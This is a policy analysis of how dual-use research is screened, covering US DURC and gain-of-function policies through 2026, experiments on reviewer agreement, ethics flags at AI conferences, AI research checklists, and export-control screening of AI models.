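The people who apply these definitions at universities are mostly biosafety officers, whose main job is to prevent accidents. In spring 2024, Gillum and colleagues surveyed 520 people in the United States who work in biosafety and biosecurity. About 70% of those who described their workload spent at least three-quarters of it on biosafety. When asked whether their workplace did research that fell under the DURC policy, 126 said yes, 231 said no, 50 did not know and the rest skipped the question.

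One in eight of those who answered could not say whether the policy applied to their own workplace. Some may have lacked access to the information, but they were specialists, and the policy at the time still had a list of 15 agents to check against. On average, respondents rated the policy 2.80 out of 5 for effectiveness at reducing risk.

Staffing also seems to matter. Among respondents from workplaces with a single biosafety specialist, 20% said their institution reviewed experiments beyond those the policy covered, compared with 56% from workplaces with five or more. Larger teams were also more likely to report DURC. Institutions that do riskier work probably hire more specialists, but larger teams may also notice more of the DURC that exists. The survey can't separate these explanations. If the second is even partly right, the number of projects flagged depends on who is available to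 review them as well as on the research.

In May 2024 the government issued a revised policy, due to take effect a year later. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop that October in which 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed it. One participant asked, "how on earth are you defining 'directly'?" and then asked the same about "reasonably". Others objected to "highly", "likely" and "potentially". One suggested borrowing the stated levels of confidence that intelligence agencies attach to their judgments.

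Participants worried mostly about false alarms. One said that people at the university changed the host range of low-risk organisms "all the time", and that reviewing every E. coli experiment on campus would take a lot of work. Another wanted a list of agents for guidance but feared that anything outside it would become "automatically okay". Several asked for real cases, with an explanation of what had worried the government about each.

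The workshop is good evidence that experienced readers found the policy's wording hard to apply. It is weaker evidence of how much they would have disagreed when applying it, because nobody gave them the same proposals to classify, as a rating study would. The organisers also chose whom to invite, and people who have to implement a rule have reasons to dislike it. But the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus and called it "a lot clearer and more specific" than the old guidance, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024) in the *New York Times*.

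### What a broad definition did in 2025

The revised policy never took effect. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed officials to revise or replace it and, in the meantime, paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. The order defined this research partly by what it had "the potential" to do, as NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) explained to grant holders.

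NIH then produced two lists from this one definition. An agency statement, reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, says that staff at NIH's infectious-disease institute identified the projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged did not. The staff had in effect run a screen and then a review, but the agency's principal deputy director called for the full list of projects that the screen had flagged.

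The number of flags was very large compared with the previous twenty years. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis. A letter from NIH to the White House listed another 172 for possible suspension. The HHS framework had produced four reviews in total. It covered a narrower class of pathogens, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the danger from laboratories is very unlikely to have grown fiftyfold in a few months. Most of the difference must come from the wording and from who applied it.

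The campaigners describe the tuberculosis projects as basic science. They have an interest in protecting that research, and their description does not show that every project was safe. But if most were safe, the broad definition had started to work like the question "could this be misused?", flagging many projects while each flag gave reviewers little information.

### The July 2026 policy, clause by clause

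The replacement policy, which the White House released in July 2026, keeps the term "dangerous gain-of-function research" and bans federal money for it. Five of the policy's seven outcomes cover six of the categories on the 2003 list. The other two, making a host population more susceptible and recreating an extinct or eradicated agent, were not on the 2003 list. Turning an agent into a weapon is no longer a separate category.

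The outcomes are no longer limited to a list of agents. They now apply to any microbe that can cause disease or other harm in a living thing, and even to microbes that spoil food or damage equipment. This should catch engineered organisms that no list could have named in advance. But the list also excluded most laboratories. Excluding them now depends on a second condition, that the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The U.S. Government gives an example, a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, but no number of cases or amount of damage. For the university with E. coli in laboratories all over campus, how much research needs review depends largely on how the biosafety office reads "significant".

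A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh a project's possible contribution to medicines and vaccines against the harm. That is sensible in a full review, but in a definition that scientists apply to their own proposals, it gives an optimistic applicant a reason to answer no.

There are two thresholds. Research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" an outcome is banned if it also meets the condition about consequences. An independent body must review research that "could potentially result in" such an outcome before the government will fund it. Two levels are better than a single yes or no, and the upper one is fairly demanding. "Seeks" refers to a goal that a reviewer can look for in the proposal, and "substantial risk" requires more than a possibility.

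The lower threshold is much looser. A scientist has to start a risk-benefit analysis if the project "may meet" the definition of research that "could potentially" produce an outcome and "could" have serious consequences. Taken literally, these three hedges together exclude very little.

The policy's own definitions contain a better test. Research "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely". Someone reviewing AI projects could use almost the same sentence to rule out the answer that any system might conceivably be misused. However, the policy defines "has the potential", while the clause that sends projects to review says "could potentially result in". Agencies could fix this by stating that the definition covers both phrases.

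Agencies do not appear to have issued the guidance by early December 2026. One part of the policy sets a 120-day deadline, which passed in November, and another sets a 180-day deadline, which falls in January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) tells grant holders that projects NIH has already paused will stay paused until the new requirements are in place. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes a separate draft biosafety policy that would cover all biohazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk work.

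Critics expect the new policy's vagueness to cause problems, but they disagree about which problems. Lipsitch, who had liked the 2024 version, said the new one could be anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology, whose journals had once sent three manuscripts in 16,000 for extra review, objected to the broad categories. The society fears that shutting down research in those categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

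**Attestations under penalty of law.** The policy requires a written statement from the scientist, and an official at the institution must certify that the application is truthful. A scientist can lose federal funding and up to five years of eligibility for deliberately answering "no" falsely, or for failing to recognise and report dangerous research that arises unexpectedly.

These penalties should discourage lying. They are less useful against honest disagreement, because a scientist who sees no "substantial risk" is making a forecast that is hard to prove false. Missing a danger can lead to lost funding but flagging a safe project can't, so a cautious university may tell its staff to answer yes when in doubt. But a yes also brings paperwork, a review that should take up to 90 days, and perhaps a refusal, and these burdens encourage people to say no. It is unclear from the policy's wording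 which pressure will be stronger.

**Audits of negative attestations.** The independent review body may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. This could be the most valuable clause in the policy, because it would supply evidence that the previous two decades lack. Suppose that scientists submit 40,000 negative attestations in a year and that 20 of them are for dangerous projects, whether or not the scientists know it. An audit of a quarter would include about 5 of the 20, and the auditors could multiply by four to estimate the total. They could then combine that total with the number of dangerous projects among the flagged ones to get the first real estimate of the screen's sensitivity. Audits may also make applicants answer more carefully.

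A single funder would learn less. Question B, the hypothetical question about harmful tasks that free tools can't complete, cleared 942 projects, 2 of which were dangerous. An audit of a quarter of the 942 would have only a 44% chance of including at least one of the dangerous projects.

The clause's wording, "may" and "up to 25%", would also allow no audits at all. The body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, but the policy does not explicitly require it to publish what the audits find. The quality of the audits would also depend on the auditors' judgment, which the H5N1 case gives some reason to doubt. The government was supposed to set up the body within 90 days. In early December, ASPR was still promising further details "at a later date", but it did say that a federally funded research centre would run the body to protect its independence.

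**Purely computational work.** The policy applies when a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent derived from computational research. The computational research itself is mostly exempt, so the question is whether the proposal includes that physical step, which is easy to answer and fairly easy to check. A laboratory that plans to build a virus designed by an AI model has to consider the seven outcomes, but the group that trained the model and posted it online probably does not.

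The exemption does not cover work that involves a country, institution or person of concern. Whether a project involves any of these, as named on a published list, is probably the least ambiguous question in the policy. For an AI project, however, the answer shows only who takes part and where, not what the model can do. The policy leaves model capabilities to an interagency group, which will monitor developments where AI and biology meet but has no stated power to review a project.

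## Experiments and surveys on reviewers and their forms

An experiment can show how often two reviewers would judge the same project differently, which committee records can't show because committees review different projects. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) offered the same four projects to 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students. Participants could rate as many as they liked, and rated just over two on average.

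The projects came from iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer organisms. One team wanted insects to carry a protective virus to crops. Another built proteins from amino acids that cells do not normally use. A third helped a fungus evade the immune systems of cockroaches so that it would kill more of them, and a fourth engineered bacteria to make psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. None of the four involved a listed pathogen or toxin, so US policy did not require anyone to review them.

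Reviewers read a packet of four to eight pages, based on the safety form the team had filled in. They answered questions about possible harms and benefits, adapted from the US government's 2014 guidance, and rated the overall risk from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Finally, they said which of eight measures they would recommend, from extra training to stopping the project.

Between 8 and 11 experts rated each project. On two projects, their ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. The experts knew far more than the students about dual use research of concern (DURC), but their ratings were no closer together than the students'. The average ratings of three projects were too similar to tell apart statistically.

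The fungus project received the lowest ratings, averaging 1.6 from the experts. Yet iGEM considers it a near miss, and later added policies on such work, because someone could use the same methods to make other pathogens deadlier. The reviewers did not know this. iGEM's opinion doesn't prove that the project was dangerous, but it is the closest thing in the study to a known answer, and the ratings contradict it.

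The experts differed even more about their field as a whole. They gave answers from 3% to 100% when asked what percentage of synthetic biology research "has the potential to be DURC", even though the survey printed the government's definition beside the question. Some of this spread probably comes from the word "potential". Someone who takes it literally can defend 100%, while someone who counts only likely harms might say 3%.

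### How much agreement chance would produce

Two experts who had rated the same project agreed, on average, on about 60% of the recommended measures, which is little more than the 58% expected by chance. The average expert endorsed 2.43 of the eight measures, or 30%. Two people who each ticked 30% of the boxes at random would both tick a given box 9% of the time and both leave it empty 49% of the time.

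Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The experts' kappa is about 0.05. This figure is rough because it doesn't allow for some measures being more popular than others, which would raise the agreement expected by chance and lower the kappa. The experts agreed more often, 81% of the time, about whether to modify or stop a project. They rarely recommended either step, so much of that agreement comes from both experts leaving the box empty.

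Raw percentages of agreement are especially misleading when flags are rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether individual points in human-written peer reviews were correct. They agreed on 85% of the points, but the kappa was 0.12, which implies that chance alone would have given 83%. Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, was 0.81 for the same judgments, so a committee with similar results could describe its agreement as slight or almost perfect depending on which statistic it used.

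A funder can avoid the argument about statistics by counting the projects that both reviewers flagged. If two reviewers each flagged 58 of 1,000 projects at random, they would agree on 89% of the projects, but both would have flagged only about 3. If the second reviewer had instead flagged 45 of the first reviewer's 58, the funder would know that both reviewers were responding to something in the proposals.

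### What a panel of five can miss

US institutions must use panels of at least five people for DURC reviews, and a panel should do better than one person. But if only a minority of experts would object to a project, a small panel may contain none of them. Two of the 8 experts who rated the insect project wanted to stop it, as did 1 of the 8 who rated the psilocybin project. Greene and colleagues calculated how often a random panel of five would include nobody with that view:

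- insect project: (1 − 2/8)⁵ = 23.7%
- psilocybin project: (1 − 1/8)⁵ = 51.3%

Two institutions could therefore treat the same project differently because of who happened to be on the panel. Adding reviewers would help, but only gradually. To have a 95% chance of including at least one objector, a panel would need 11 members for the insect project and 23 for the psilocybin project.

These percentages come from very few people. With 2 objectors out of 8, the true share of experts who would stop the insect project could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 65%, so the chance that a panel has no objector could be anywhere from 85% down to less than 1%. A single objector also may not persuade the other four members. Greene and colleagues point out that groups whose members start in agreement tend to become more certain as they talk, which would fit anecdotal reports that institutional panels approve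 nearly everything.

Real committees may disagree less than these reviewers did. The reviewers worked alone and could not question the teams, and several complained that they had too little information. The researchers also chose projects that had raised concern before, from a competition that bans work with the most dangerous pathogens, so none was obviously safe or obviously dangerous. Most proposals that a screen receives are easier to judge, and experts may agree about those. Without clear cases of both kinds, the study can measure how much reviewers agree but not whether the form helps them tell dangerous projects from safe ones. Greene and colleagues recommend including such cases in future studies.

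### Asking reviewers how the harm would happen

The study's most useful remedy is to make reviewers write down what could be harmed and how. Under the government's guidance, they judge the likelihood and size of a harm, but two reviewers can both rate a project 3 for unrelated reasons. One might fear that the organism will escape from the laboratory and the other that a hostile reader will copy the method, and those two risks would need different safeguards.

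Colleagues can also check a stated mechanism. "This model could be misused" is hard to dispute, but "Someone with no training could use this model to break into a hospital's network" specifies an attacker, a target and a level of skill, so a specialist can test the claim or explain why the attack would fail. Greene and colleagues did not test whether stating a mechanism brings ratings closer together. It might at first reveal more disagreement, which would still be better than hiding that disagreement behind an average.

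Some disagreements need only a clearer instruction. Students gave the psilocybin project an average risk of 3.5 and experts gave it 1.8, possibly because they differed on whether making an illegal drug counts as dual use. One sentence on the form could settle that question. Greene and colleagues also suggest giving reviewers background facts, such as how often similar projects succeed and roughly how many people have the skills to misuse them. Before a discussion, members should form their views privately and then each present them in full, so that the most senior person does not steer the discussion.

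Forms can leave out questions on which reviewers already agree. Reviewers recommended extra security for the psilocybin project more than 80% of the time, so institutions could require it for work on psychoactive drugs unless a team applies for an exception. If a safeguard is cheap, a committee can adopt it without first agreeing how large the risk is.

Differences in values are harder to remove, because two reviewers can agree on the facts and still accept different levels of risk. Greene and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets a very low risk limit that nearly everyone would accept and requires whatever measures are needed to get below it. They acknowledge that the risk of someone misusing research is much harder to model than the risk of a reactor accident.

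### Ethics flags at AI conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at large conferences, where three to five reviewers typically read each paper. The 2026 review form of the International Conference on Machine Learning, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), has an optional box to tick "if you believe there are ethical issues with this paper". Reviewers who tick it can choose from categories that include plagiarism, privacy, legal compliance and "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact". NeurIPS, another leading conference, has a similar list on its form, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026).

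AI conferences flag a far larger share of papers with these boxes than the biology journals did. In 2023, NeurIPS flagged 502 papers, about one in 27, compared with one in 2,600 at Nature's publisher. The rates aren't directly comparable because most categories on the AI forms don't concern dangerous misuse.

Many of the flags were false alarms. According to NeurIPS (2022), the conference's ethics reviewers confirmed a problem in 31 of 81 flagged papers on datasets and benchmarks, and found no apparent issue in 103 of 419 flagged papers in the main track. At NAACL, a conference on language processing, the chairs had to remove spurious flags before passing the rest to their ethics committee. Still, flags can be well worth checking even when only 38% are correct, as in the datasets track. It is much less clear which problems went unflagged, because the ethics reviewers saw only flagged papers.

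The best recent evidence on agreement between reviewers comes from Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues' *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). They collected 47,893 submissions to ICLR, a third major conference, and found that 2,498 had an ethics flag. They read the full review history of 25 flagged papers, and in most of these only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern.

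This points to low agreement, but the box was optional, so it is hard to be sure. A reviewer who considered the ethics and found no problem leaves the same empty box as one who never thought about it. Requiring a yes or no would separate the two, at least among reviewers who take the question seriously. The 25 papers were also hand-picked, and each had at least one flag.

Nobody seems to have asked a set of reviewers to rate the same AI proposals for danger, as Greene and colleagues did in biology, but conferences have shown how to run such a test. NeurIPS (2021) picked 10% of its papers at random and gave each two chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers. A similar experiment in 2014 suggested that a different set of reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

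A funder could copy this design, but it would learn more by sending every flagged proposal to a second set of reviewers, mixed with an equal number of unflagged ones, than by sending a random sample. If its question flagged 58 of 1,000 proposals, a random sample of 100 would include only about 6 flagged ones.

### Prompting reflection and sorting projects

Some forms are meant to make applicants think, and they can do that well while being useless for screening. Reflection has worked if people change their projects after answering, while screening has worked if dangerous projects get different answers from safe ones. "How might someone misuse your work?" may be an excellent prompt for reflection, because every team can learn something by answering it. But if every team gives a thoughtful answer, a reviewer cannot use the answers to decide which four of forty proposals to read.

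Conference organisers often want ethics rules both to raise awareness and to keep unethical work from being published. These were the main goals that emerged when Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the computer security community about its conferences for *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026). The conferences had never clearly stated their goals. The chairs of NeurIPS 2021 chose education, calling their ethics review "educational, not prohibitive", according to *Examining responsibility and deliberation* (2022).

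Using a reflective statement to sort projects can reward compliance rather than reflection. USENIX Security, one of the conferences that Hantke and colleagues studied, made an ethics section compulsory for 2025. It rejected over 20% of papers in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing, so the rule mainly caught authors who hadn't read the instructions. Several interviewees expected that heavier rules would encourage authors to merely comply, for example by having a language model write the section.

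A reviewer may learn little about the work from even a sincere statement. One reviewer interviewed for *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) said that reviewers can determine only whether authors "address the ethics issues in their write-up". *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025) notes that a one-line statement may come from a harmless project with nothing to report or from a harmful one whose authors would rather not discuss it. A long list of risks is also ambiguous, because a careful team with a safe project may write more than a careless team with a dangerous one.

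Reflection doesn't always change people's judgments either. Greene and colleagues had the students rate each project twice, once after reading about it and again after answering the questions about harms and benefits. The average rating hardly moved (p = 0.83; a change at least this large would be very common even if the questions had no effect), so there is no sign that the questions made students as a group see more or less risk. Individual students may still have changed their ratings in opposite directions, with the changes cancelling out in the average.

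Stanford's Ethics and Society Review is a stronger test of reflection because it asks researchers about their own projects while they can still change them. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year. Researchers who apply to an AI funding programme write a statement about their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. At least two panellists from different fields read the statement and respond, and the programme releases the money only when the process is complete.

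The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. It asked for further answers on all six large grants and 10 of the 35 smaller ones, and eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the 35 smaller grants, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. They most often raised harms to particular groups of people (11 projects), and they raised misuse as a new concern on 8.

In a survey afterwards, 58% of the 26 respondents said that the process had influenced the design of their project, though people like to say that advice was useful. Of the 16 people the researchers interviewed, four could name a specific change, and six more said that their projects were too new to tell. One team rebuilt its research question around privacy. The samples are small, but the review does seem to sometimes change what researchers do.

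Timing may explain part of this. One Stanford interviewee could not act on the panel's advice because the data were already collected. Conference reviewers nearly always see a project at that stage. Nishi and colleagues tracked 446 flagged ICLR papers that were rejected or withdrawn and later appeared elsewhere. In 217, they saw no change related to the concern, and in 153 the authors mainly changed the wording. The authors changed their methods or procedures in only 76 (17%). The study leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, so it may understate the effect. It also can't show that the flags caused the changes.

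Stanford's process is less convincing as a way of sorting projects. Panellists screened proposals by giving each a private score from 1 ("no concern") to 5 ("very concerned"), which the chairs used to decide which projects to discuss. Bernstein and colleagues expected different panellists to give similar scores but called for a study to check. The kappa of 0.96 they report measures whether two researchers put comments under the same themes when they analysed the text, not whether two panellists would be equally worried by the same proposal.

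The written prompt, "What are the most important challenges you face with your project?", was unlikely to separate dangerous projects from safe ones. An engineer complained that it amounted to "what do you think is wrong?" and wanted specific questions instead. At first, many researchers named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require a plan for reducing it. That change makes sense when the aim is to improve projects. But reviewers who screen projects need to know how likely the harm is, so they should ask for evidence that a risk is unlikely rather than discourage researchers from arguing it.

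One team, which was building models to interpret satellite images, did offer an argument of that kind. It said its work would add little to mass surveillance because authoritarian governments could already collect the data for such models. The panel noticed that this relied on an assumption about which data those governments would prefer. Unlike most of the statements, the team's included a claim that someone could investigate.

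By 2024 the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals, and Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, reported that "motivated misuse" had come up in 61% of the institute's projects. A flag raised that often would barely separate dangerous projects from safe ones. If 10 of 1,000 such projects were dangerous and misuse came up in all 10, it would also come up in 600 of the 990 safe ones, for a likelihood ratio of about 1.65. The figure may be partly due to the form, because the organisers added a list of common issues to the instructions after the first year, and people are more likely to mention a risk they have just seen listed.

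One team was building a tool to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and the examples in the same list led them to realise that someone could use the tool to design poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and monitor who used it, but the panel pressed them to do more because the tool would be so attractive to malicious users. The researchers consulted officials and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel, which began to develop its own. The reflective question worked in this case, but the project stood out from the rest of the 61% because it would be so useful to a poisoner, and a screen would need a direct question about that.

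### Checklists for AI researchers

Some researchers have proposed forms that ask about AI risks more specifically. For *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who work on language processing and used the answers to write an eight-item checklist. Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrote the seven DURC categories for language models. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) includes a sheet of 15 questions about existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

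The table gives estimates of how an honest applicant would answer items from these forms for the hospital's summariser, the homework tutor and the network-intrusion model.

| Item | Summariser | Tutor | Intrusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can any scientific artefacts you create be used for military application?" (Kaffee and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did your institution's ethics board review the work for dual use and approve it? (Kaffee and colleagues, reworded) | Probably | No | No |
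| Does it lower the barriers to malicious use? (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, reworded as a question) | Yes, slightly | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on? (Hendrycks and Mazeika, reworded) | No | No | Probably not |
| How might the work speed up general AI progress or bring existential risks closer? (Hendrycks and Mazeika, reworded) | A paragraph | A paragraph | A paragraph |

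Four of the eight items on the language-processing checklist ask whether "any scientific artefacts you create" can be used for surveillance, military purposes, oppression or manipulation. An army could use the summariser for intelligence reports and the tutor to train recruits, so these items have the same fault as "could this be misused?" The other four ask about intended use, training, resources and approval. An outsider could check some of those answers, but the answers depend more on the institution than on how dangerous the project is. For example, a start-up with no ethics board would fail the approval item whatever it was building.

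The checklist may still be useful for reflection. Only 48 of the 256 people who began the survey finished it. Of those who did, 77% considered dual use at least somewhat important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. About a third, the largest group, did nothing to prevent misuse. Those who finished were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so the real gap could be wider.

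Kaffee and colleagues also asked participants to rate how vulnerable their own tasks were to misuse, from 1 to 5, and these answers differed more from one project to the next. Average ratings ranged from 2.7 for retrieving and mining text to 4.3 for language-processing applications, and ratings varied widely within each area. Some averages rest on as few as three answers, and participants were judging their own work. But a scale at least records differences that a yes-or-no answer would miss.

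The original DURC categories describe what an experiment would change, but the versions by Grinbaum and Adomaitis mostly describe what capable language models are like, so they fit any such model. For example, a category about extending a pathogen's host range became a statement that cheap models widen the range of people who can misuse them.

A form could easily restore the comparison by asking whether the project itself lets less skilled or less wealthy people do a specified harmful task. Grinbaum and Adomaitis similarly turned the category about defeating vaccines into an observation that language models have outpaced countermeasures such as watermarks, the hidden marks that identify machine-written text. The question "Does this project defeat an existing safeguard?" would pass the homework tutor but flag a tool for removing watermarks and the intrusion model, whose developers are training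 it to stop refusing requests.

Eight of the 15 questions on the existential-risk sheet are boxes to tick, and the rest need a written answer. Several are good prompts. Hendrycks and Mazeika included the one in the last row of the table to make authors argue against their own paper. The box about "general goals" lists some twenty kinds of progress, from classification and planning to "executing clear instructions". A strict reader could tick it for nearly any machine-learning paper, while its authors might honestly leave it blank.

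The sheet also differs from a misuse screen in that its boxes are mainly for identifying work that makes AI more capable in general. The intrusion project removes the refusals from an already capable model, so it might get no ticks for capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer settles whether a project reduces existential risk. They also filled in sheets for five papers as examples, but they chose papers that they believed reduced the risk, so readers cannot tell from the examples whether a harmful paper's sheet would look different.

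Soon after the sheet appeared, readers of Scholl's *Safetywashing* (2022), an essay about projects that misleadingly present themselves as good for safety, argued over whether the sheet would help. One commenter compared it to the safety questionnaires in undergraduate psychology courses, which students filled in just before the deadline to justify what they already wanted to do. The commenter thought almost any AI paper could claim some remote benefit. An employee of Hendrycks replied that a written claim gives critics something definite to challenge, while researchers who only talk about safety can change their story to suit the audience.

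The reply is convincing if someone challenges the answers. At ICLR, Nishi and colleagues found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. They recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, so that an independent reviewer can ask what happened to the concern.

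## Export-control screening and its use on AI models in 2026

An exporter who gets a screening question wrong can face criminal charges, a harsher penalty than any ethics checklist carries. In the United States, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets the questions. Its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Exporters answer the questions themselves and apply for a licence if their answers show they need one.

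### Five questions about a sale

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

Before any of these, the exporter checks whether the regulations apply at all. With a few exceptions, they don't apply to software and technical information that is already public. The group that wants to post its network-intrusion model for anyone to download would therefore probably leave the process here, even though the free download is a large part of what makes the project dangerous. (Americans still may not support a foreign weapons programme, even with public material.)

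**What is the item, and where is it going?** The exporter looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry gives the reasons for the control, and a chart shows which countries exporters need a licence to ship to for those reasons. An exporter who is unsure can ask BIS to classify the item. Items that the regulations cover but the list omits fall into a residual class called EAR99. Exporters can usually send these abroad without a licence unless there is a problem with the user, the use or an embargo.

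**Who will use it, and for what?** The catch-all rules behind these questions apply even to EAR99 items. Some restrict sales to particular companies and people, and others restrict sales for weapons programmes. The fifth question covers the customer's other business, because selling to a firm that finances or ships goods for a weapons project may be prohibited whatever the firm is buying.

In 2021, BIS created a catch-all rule on foreign military intelligence. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* bars anyone from knowingly supplying any item covered by the EAR to military-intelligence users without a licence, which BIS presumes that it will refuse. The rule applies to China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a further group that includes Iran and North Korea, and it names agencies such as Russia's GRU. The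 restricted uses all involve weapons and other military equipment, but the rule also covers the agencies as users, so it would apply to a GRU translator who wanted a chatbot for work unrelated to weapons.

The catch-all rules depend on what the exporter knows or has reason to know, so an exporter could try to avoid them by never asking. BIS warns companies not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what a product is for. A company that does this can still be liable, and the self-blinding usually counts against it.

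The same guidance gives 29 examples of red flags, which are signs that a customer may be planning an unlawful use or resale. A customer might turn down routine training, pay cash for something very expensive, or avoid saying whether the product will leave the country. In another example, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers.

An exporter who sees a red flag has to investigate. If reason for concern remains, the exporter should drop the sale or take the facts to BIS. An exporter who sees no red flag can generally take the customer's word. The red flags are therefore a separate screen, because exporters generally check a customer's statements only when they see one.

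### Deemed exports and "is informed" letters

If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, US law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even if nothing crosses a border. For example, an American company may need a licence before it shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer in its California office. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

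The rule depends on the word "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 explanation that merely seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release. The rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read.

BIS can also notify a company by letter that certain exports now need a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Under the military-intelligence rule, BIS can send one if it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a prohibited user. The exporter's knowledge no longer matters, because the government has made the judgment. The letter takes effect immediately, and the exporter must halt any covered shipment already on its way.

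Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letters are private and often come before a public rule. They let officials act quickly on a danger that no list covers, but other companies can't read them to find out what the government considers dangerous.

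### Which questions still work for a general-purpose model

The table compares a precision lathe with a chatbot that a company offers online in most countries. The last column is an estimate of how much the answers still vary.

| Question | Lathe | Chatbot | Does the answer still separate cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it? | Measurements match an entry or they don't | No entry for general-purpose models | No |
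| Where is it going? | A delivery address | Nearly everywhere | Between customers, but hardly between chatbots |
| Who will use it? | Usually one buyer | Perhaps millions of account holders | Yes, if the company can identify them |
| What will they do with it? | Cut metal parts, often of a known kind | Many things, which change from day to day | Only for customers with a specific, stated use |
| What does the supplier know? | What it learns before delivery | What it learns from sign-ups and from use | Yes, if the supplier looks |

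The screening questions about users apply best to AI models, but the red flags have to change with the product. A bakery that orders lasers stands out because few bakeries need them, but a bakery that subscribes to a chatbot is an ordinary customer. Another red flag is a product too advanced for the destination country's industry, which doesn't work for chatbots because they need little more than an internet connection. Evasive answers are still suspicious, but a customer who signs up on a website may never speak to anyone.

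A lathe maker may never see its machine again after delivery, but an AI company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse for as long as the customer uses it. The company loses this advantage if it publishes the model.

These questions are mostly about customers. They can help a company decide whom to serve, but a committee choosing among forty AI proposals also needs to know which models would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

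### Training compute in place of an item description

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to answer the screening question "What is it?" for AI by creating a list entry for model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with enough computing power can use them to run a copy. The rule required a licence to send weights anywhere in the world if the developer kept them private and had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). At a quadrillion operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips running continuously would take about 116 days to reach that number.

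Training compute has some of the advantages of the lathe entry. Developers know roughly how much they have used, and an auditor can check the figure against records of chips and running time. Most projects fall far below the threshold, so a hospital that adapts a small model to summarise notes could answer no in a minute.

But compute measures only the effort that went into a model. A company could train a very large model that is poor at breaking into networks. As training methods improve, another company could train a dangerously skilled model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The network-intrusion project would again fall outside the rule, which exempted models whose weights anyone can download.

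A second exemption covered private models less powerful than the best downloadable ones, even if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. This clause may have been the most informative part of the control, because it roughly tested marginal uplift. It also meant the control would weaken automatically as downloadable models improved.

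The control was never really tested, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect, although many people had taken the announcement to mean it was gone. BIS formally rescinded the rule, including its entry for model weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

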